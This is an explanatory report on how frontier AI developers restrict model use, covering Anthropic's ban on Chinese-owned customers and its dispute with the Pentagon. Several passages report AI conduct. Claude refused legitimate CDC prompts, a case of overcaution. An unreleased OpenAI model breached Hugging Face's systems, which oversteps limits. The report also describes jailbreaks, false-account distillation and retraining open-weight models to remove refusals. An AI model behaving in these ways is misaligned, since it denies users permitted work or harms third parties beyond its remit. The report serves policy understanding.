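# Safety policies as a basis for deciding who may use a frontier AI model

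## How developers set the conditions for using a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. A handful of companies train such models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT series and Google makes Gemini. These developers publish rules about safe use, which for some years mainly forbade particular uses, such as writing malware. Since September 2025 developers have used the rules to make larger decisions, including which firms may be customers and when to turn down a government. The US government has contested some of those decisions and has begun to control access to new models itself.

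### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can decide who uses its model mainly because of where the model runs. A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and the software that runs it. With a hosted model, the file stays on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud partner. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers without ever receiving the file. The developer or its partner can therefore block any request or close the account that sent it.

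The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with strong enough hardware can download the model and run it from then on without asking permission. The developer may attach licence conditions, but it cannot see users' requests or cut off their access, and a user with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a decision to release weights can make earlier safety reports obsolete, and testers who expect such a release should try retraining the model as an attacker would.

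When a cloud partner hosts a model, customers do not get the model file, but the developer sees less of how they use the model. Under its terms for customers who use Claude through Google's Vertex platform, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but not what customers wrote (Anthropic, 2024).

### The four instruments

Developers of hosted models combine four methods to control use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its traffic with classifiers, require customers to accept a usage policy by contract, and limit access to the model or some of its abilities to users who meet set conditions. The last method is called access gating.

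Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help in stealing passwords. Refusals need no staff or extra software, and the trained behavior remains part of the model wherever it is run. But a model does not always refuse when it should, and users write prompts (jailbreaks) that trick it into answering. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Other layers of protection are still needed to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

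Refusals also affect legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

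A classifier is a separate program that reads requests, answers or, in newer systems, the model's internal activity, and estimates whether they fall into a prohibited category. It can block an answer in real time or flag an account for review. Because it is separate from the model, the developer can make it stricter or looser without retraining the model. A classifier cannot tell what a user intends. Anthropic acknowledges this in its *Usage Policy*, telling users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI warned users of Astra that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, even tasks with no visible link to cybersecurity.

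The usage policy, also known as an acceptable use policy, is a contractually binding list of uses that the developer forbids or allows only under certain conditions. Individual users accept Anthropic's policy when they accept its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and the 2024 terms for Vertex customers also required those customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users complied with it. Whether a policy allows a use can depend on facts that no software could determine from a prompt, such as whether the owner of a computer system agreed to a test or whether a person consented to tracking. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

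If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the user, slow or limit the account, or close it, but someone has to notice the breach first. On Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security agencies, the limits on military use are purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found.

Access gating sets conditions that users must meet before their first request to a model. Some conditions depend on location. Anthropic supports only certain regions and forbids customers from passing on access in breach of that rule. Other conditions depend on who the user is and what they will use the model for. Anthropic has two programmes that offer adjusted safeguards to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar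 scheme, which began in February 2026 and included an invitation-only tier for the most permissive models.

Restricting access is the firmest of the four controls, since people without access can't try to trick the model. But it only determines who gets access. A verified user may still lie about a project, lend out an account or lose a password, and OpenAI holds trusted users to the same usage policies as everyone else.

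### The same request from a bank and from a stranger

OpenAI explains its scheme with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come before a repair or an attack. In a similar hypothetical case, a bank might paste code from its own payment software into a hosted model and ask it to find flaws, and a stranger who had obtained the same code could send the same request.

The two senders submit identical text, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests will treat them the same way. It will probably help both, because nothing in the request is plainly malicious.

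The classifiers have no more information at the first message, and they will probably allow a plain code review. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, ordinary users could get secure code review from Astra but not working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). So the bank and the stranger get the same list of flaws. If either then asks for an exploit, the classifiers should intervene, which hinders the stranger's attack but also stops the bank from proving that a flaw is real. An account's history may help to tell them apart, as OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it rates as higher risk.

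Anthropic's usage policy treats the two cases differently. The bank may test a system it owns, but the stranger may not because the owner never gave permission. This is the right distinction, but Anthropic can only tell which case applies from evidence outside the prompt, such as a complaint from the bank or a pattern across several accounts. By then the stranger has the answers. Anthropic can close the account, but the stranger can try to open another, even though the policy forbids that too.

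With access gating, a bank that wants to test its systems applies for verified access, shows who it is and what it wants to test, and gets a version of the service that will build the exploit. A stranger who wants the same exploit but doesn't apply, or fails the check, remains blocked. A dishonest employee of the bank would still pass the check. The stranger could also avoid the check by running a comparable open-weight model, if one exists, because its only safeguards would be refusals that retraining can remove. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to provide its own best tools to defenders first. If that expectation is right, access gating mostly delays attackers.

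### From a test result to a release decision

How strictly a developer restricts access to a new model depends largely on what it finds when it tests the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a restricted release.

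OpenAI's framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical in any field also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

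Under OpenAI's framework, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score, and it can order deeper tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff must show that the planned safeguards reduce the risk far enough. They may argue for this partly on the basis of "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. A finding about the model can therefore lead OpenAI to choose which customers may use it. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

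Astra went through this process in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls. In later tests supervised by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating, and that it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, with its *Safety overview* (2026). Most users got a version with the advanced hacking abilities blocked, while a small group of testers could use more of them.

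For the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. OpenAI delayed only parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. It also judged when they were good enough, although it wanted to sell the model. OpenAI has since said that the framework will change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by 18 August, after the Astra finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September rating still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

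Anthropic relies less on fixed triggers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help to people with basic training and one for help to expert teams that want to build something new. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up. None covers cyberattacks, so Anthropic cannot use these thresholds as the basis for holding back a model because of its hacking skills.

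For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer.

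Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter on paper. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped commitments that applied regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change means that crossing a threshold no longer determines what happens next.

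Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its policy calls for a delay at that threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, the decision to delay is discretionary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive classed the company's steps as voluntary actions (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

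### Governments as customers and as lawmakers

Government customers got special terms early. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. That month OpenAI deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national-security work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

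Anthropic kept its general bans and made exceptions in individual contracts. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy*, in force from June 2024, let the company agree different terms with certain governments. *Expanding access to Claude for government* described these exceptions as meant for "carefully selected government agencies". The help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example of an exception. Bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance still applied to the selected agencies.

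In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, although its policy for Llama banned military use. Llama's weights were already public, so these users could already run the model, and the change gave them permission to do so. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The pledge limited what Google itself would build and was never a condition on customers.

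By the autumn of 2025, none of the four companies refused customers simply for being military. Anthropic's current policy still bans weapons development and many forms of surveillance for ordinary customers, but the company still reserves the right to agree other terms with a government if it judges the safeguards adequate. Whichever developer the Pentagon buys from, the contract now matters more than the published policy. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

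The government was a buyer in these dealings, so developers could refuse to sell to it. But a state can also make public law, which includes statutes, regulations and the orders that agencies issue within their legal powers. The state can enforce public law against everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, while a usage policy binds only those who accept it. Developers are themselves subject to public law, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit those two laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that no current law requires.

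## Anthropic's 2025 rule on Chinese-owned customers

Until September 2025, Anthropic's regional limits depended on where a customer was. Its 2024 terms for Vertex customers, for instance, let them use Claude only in countries and regions that Anthropic supported, which did not include China. But a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a supported country and open an account there, and some did.

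On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations whose owners control them from places where it does not sell, such as China, "regardless of where they operate" (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule covers any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", but it can also apply below that threshold. If a Chinese company held 40% of a firm and appointed most of its board, Anthropic could argue that the firm was under Chinese control and exclude it too.

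Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the list of supported regions part of every business customer's agreement, along with the usage policy, so the list is contractually binding. The rule also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea and affects more than Anthropic's direct customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are among the firms it could affect. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, as saying that no major US AI company had imposed a formal public ban of this kind before.

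Anthropic argued mainly that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It said a subsidiary abroad would find it hard to refuse, whatever its managers wanted. Anthropic also feared that such firms would build applications for hostile militaries, or would train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic did not estimate in the announcement how much revenue it would lose.

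Most of Anthropic's usage policy concerns what people do with Claude, but the ownership rule applies regardless of use. A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore may not use Claude to translate its menus, while a Singaporean-owned chain may. A bank can get wider access for security testing by explaining its project, but a company that Anthropic excludes for its ownership cannot gain access this way, because its project doesn't change who owns it.

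### Working out who owns a customer

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 30% of a Singapore software firm directly and another 25% through a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary. Singaporean investors own the remaining 45%. The rule excludes the firm because the Shanghai company's direct and indirect stakes add up to 55%. A check that looked at each shareholder separately would miss this, since neither stake exceeds 50%.

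The answer is less clear if the Shanghai company owns only 60% of the subsidiary. One method multiplies the shares along the chain, so the subsidiary's 25% stake counts as 15%. The total is then 45%, and the firm passes. The US Treasury uses another method for its sanctions, which treats a majority-owned subsidiary's holdings as its owner's. The full 25% then counts, the total is again 55%, and the firm fails. Anthropic's announcement covers indirect ownership but doesn't specify which method applies.

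To apply the test, Anthropic would need a full, current list of the firm's shareholders, the owners of each shareholder, and the headquarters of every company in the chain. If the Shanghai company sold 6% of the firm to a Singaporean investor, the total would fall from 55% to 49% and the firm would pass the numerical test. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the Shanghai company still controlled the firm in some other way, which might depend on voting rights or a private agreement between shareholders.

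An ordinary sign-up provides little of this information. Anthropic could ask for company records, but for a small account the check might cost more than the account brings in. The numerical test counts only shares held by companies, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore could personally own the whole firm without triggering it.

### The Commerce Department's 50% rule

Later in September 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a similar test for exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive certain American goods, software and technology. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that, before the change, restrictions on a listed company applied only to parts of it that were not legally distinct, such as branch offices, so a separately incorporated subsidiary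 could still buy the restricted items.

On 30 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the new "Affiliates Rule", *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any entity that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed entities. This threshold is slightly stricter than Anthropic's "more than 50%", because it also covers an equal joint venture with a listed Chinese company.

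In most other respects Anthropic's rule is much broader. The Commerce Department counts only owners it has listed, so its rule would restrict the Singapore software firm only if listed owners together held at least 50% of it. Anthropic counts every company headquartered in an unsupported region, whatever its business.

Under the Commerce Department's rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but cannot work out the size of the stake must get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Anthropic's announcement contains no equivalent instruction.

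The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of December 2026. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as one of several concessions in trade talks with China, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The suspension applied to all countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its own suspension of several trade measures by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

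The two rules also differ in who can check and challenge them. The Commerce Department publishes the Entity List, so a company can look up whether the government has listed its owner. An exporter can apply for a licence, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) generally presumes it will refuse. A listed company can ask for removal, and the bureau estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. The public has less influence over the rule itself, because the bureau can change it without consulting anyone first. When the bureau extended the suspension, it did not consider the comments it had received on the original rule. The government can fine or prosecute exporters who break the rule while it is in force.

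Anthropic's rule is public, but outsiders cannot see how the company applies it to particular customers. The announcement offers no licence, exemption or appeal to a firm that disputes its classification. Anthropic enforces the rule itself by refusing service, and it has no power over a customer that moves to another developer.

A newer public rule, now in force, also considers a customer's ownership. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. It aims to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments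 by renting the chips in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That aim resembles Anthropic's concern about foreign subsidiaries, but the rule governs chips rather than models.

### How OpenAI and Google treat the same firms

OpenAI and Google have both sold to customers that Anthropic excludes. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both companies confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because being listed does not by itself stop American companies from selling to a firm. Alibaba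 is contesting its listing in court.

OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," the company told the Financial Times, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The Singapore software firm might therefore get an OpenAI account and keep it as long as it didn't misuse the models.

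OpenAI has acted on conduct at least once, in June 2026, when it cut off users affiliated with Alibaba from its API, the interface through which software connects to its models. It disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. OpenAI suspected the users of distillation and informed the US authorities, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). The suspension shows that OpenAI can sometimes catch customers after letting them in, but by then they may already have collected the answers they wanted.

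Google offers its models in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It argues that geographical limits alone do little because skilled users can get around them.

### Resellers and false accounts

The ownership rule works only if Anthropic knows who its customers are, and the firms it most wants to exclude have good reason to hide their identity. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax), which had used over 24,000 false accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

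Other users buy access from resellers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes May 2026 research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found a busy market in resold access to Claude, at prices as low as a tenth of the official rate. Some sellers used shared subscriptions, mass-registered accounts or stolen card details. In these cases Anthropic may see only the reseller's account, and checking who owns it would reveal nothing about the people using Claude through it.

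Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that its ban was hard to enforce, and it had begun to close some of the workarounds the week before, according to InternetUA. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have also started sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect distillation that breaks their terms.

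### Arguments over the rule

A usage policy relies on customers' promises, and a company may be unable to keep a promise that its government can override. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese-owned firm might intend to use Claude only for customer service and still have to hand over data or software later. If so, it is reasonable for Anthropic to ask about ownership as well as intended use. But the announcement gave no example of a customer that had come under such pressure, and the rule treats an AI laboratory and a hotel chain alike, though the danger is surely greater with the laboratory.

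The evidence for the risk of distillation is stronger. Anthropic's 2024 terms already barred Vertex customers from training competing models without its approval, and the ownership rule lets it turn away some likely copiers in advance. But the three laboratories in the February disclosure used fraudulent accounts, which a rule about declared owners does little to prevent.

The White House has also objected to copying, but on narrower grounds. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable while defending legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. His position supports punishing conduct, as OpenAI did with the Alibaba users, but does not require excluding every Chinese-owned firm.

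Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rule. Its announcement named competition with American and allied technology companies as one of the dangers, and Anthropic is one of those companies. Anthropic gave up paying customers, which suggests that money was not its only motive, but keeping Claude away from future rivals could eventually be worth more than the lost sales.

OpenAI's remark about nationality raises a fairness problem. Anthropic's numerical test is based on where an owner is headquartered, not on anyone's citizenship. But the staff of a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore, many of whom may be Singaporean, lose a useful tool because of shareholders they did not choose.

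Excluded firms can also turn to Chinese models. The absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models need only be useful and available to win users. After the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Chinese open-weight models could benefit.

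A hotel chain could probably switch to another model easily. Chinese AI laboratories seem to find American models harder to replace, since they would otherwise have had little reason to use 24,000 false accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites sources who see the crackdown on distillation and the limits on chips as threats to Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, though that estimate doesn't cover the loss of Claude.

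## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude

In September 2025, the same month Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers, the Pentagon asked the company to lift its limits on what the US military could do with Claude. Anthropic agreed to lift most of them but kept two. By March 2026 the Pentagon had cancelled its agreement with Anthropic and formally declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, and the emails and memoranda that the government then filed in court record the talks in unusual detail.

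### Claude on military systems

The Department of Defense started using Claude in late 2024 through an arrangement with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, according to The Washington Times (2026). In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, the models Anthropic built for national-security agencies. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

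Officials did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem during this period. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before the last days of the dispute.

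Anthropic had already loosened its usual safeguards for these customers. It trained Claude Gov to work with classified material, which the commercial model may refuse to handle. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

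The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these purely contractual bans. Once the company supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it with a newer one, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test first. If an officer used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, the model's training might lead it to refuse some of the requests, but nothing would alert Anthropic. The company could act only if it heard about the project from someone else, and then only by complaining of a breach or declining to supply the next model.

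The refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) got from the commercial Claude in 2025 were a different problem from the two contractual bans, though the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic. CDC staff ran into the refusals directly, while a military user could break the bans without noticing any obstacle. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed them. Accidental refusals can be fixed by adapting the model to the agency, and the Pentagon already had an adapted model.

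### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The Pentagon made the demand during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that this happened in September 2025 and was the first time the department had insisted on such a term.

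An "all lawful uses" clause overrides the developer's usage policy, so the customer may use the model for anything legal, even tasks the developer thinks it will do badly.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were narrower than they may sound, since Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence and called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He also accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical and offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough for them. The department had not accepted that offer by late February.

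Anthropic's technical objection to lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. Language models make mistakes and sometimes behave unpredictably, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. An error by a model controlling a weapon could kill American troops or civilians. Amodei added that autonomous weapons need safeguards that do not yet exist.

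On surveillance, Anthropic warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model might also gather the records of every American who had stayed at the same hotel. But Anthropic's main objection was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law was not written to deal with them.

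In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. This explanation fits the weapons restriction fairly well but is less convincing for surveillance, where a more accurate model would make Anthropic's main worry worse. Anthropic also argued from its values, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict them and undermine the purpose for which its founders created the company.

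### From a negotiating demand to an order

On 9 January 2026, while the talks continued, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand a department-wide policy. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add an "any lawful use" term to contracts. In his memorandum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". As Defense One (2026) reads the clause, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

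This made a compromise harder, because the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, could no longer accept either of Anthropic's exceptions without departing from the Secretary's order.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March, and the court described their private talks as consistently respectful. The two sides were less polite in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on democracies' own use of AI, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

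A question about a military raid added to the distrust. According to Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took a question from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the department or raising concerns with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael later cited the incident as evidence against the company. The court could not tell from the government's files whether the Anthropic employee had asked about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Nobody disputed that before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

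### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

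Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining tools. A threat only to cancel the contract would have carried little weight, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A designation would also cost Anthropic business with defence contractors, and compulsion would stop it from leaving with its restrictions intact. The Pentagon could use designation if it could manage without Claude, and compulsion otherwise.

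Congress wrote the designation for suppliers that might sabotage a system. If Hegseth had really feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the software would have been a strange remedy. Force makes more sense when an essential supplier is unreliable. If the only maker of an engine part keeps missing deliveries, for example, a government might reasonably force it to fill orders while looking for a replacement.

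Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company also said it was not walking away from the negotiations (O'Brien, 2026).

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped a firm that sold food to army bases from using Claude for its payroll. Yet Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI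 announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The talks continued even then. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth, dated 3 March, confirming the designation. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

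In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published the same day, Amodei argued that the letter had a much narrower reach than Hegseth's post, covering customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The designation rested on two statutes. The California court rejected the designation under one in August, and the appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

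### Whether a supplier's limits amount to a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. After a court ruling in April let the designation stand for the time being, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)). That principle is sound, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has the same control over a software company. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's restrictions interfered with that.

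Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later produced no evidence that the company could do so, and its lawyers stopped relying on the claim.

Another of Michael's complaints has more merit. He told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role in operational decisions. If Michael's account is right, the proposal was poor, since a commander under attack cannot wait to reach a company executive. But a commander would have needed to call only for a use that fell under one of the two bans, and the software would not have enforced the requirement.

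A fixed ban in a contract is easier to accept, because the Pentagon knows about it beforehand and can buy another product for that purpose, but the parties may disagree about what it covers. For example, a drone might use Claude to pick out and attack armoured vehicles within an area that an officer has approved. The Pentagon might argue that the officer decided to attack, while Anthropic might reply that the drone chose the targets. Anthropic could not ground the drone, but it could refuse to supply the next version of Claude, leaving the Pentagon with an ageing model.

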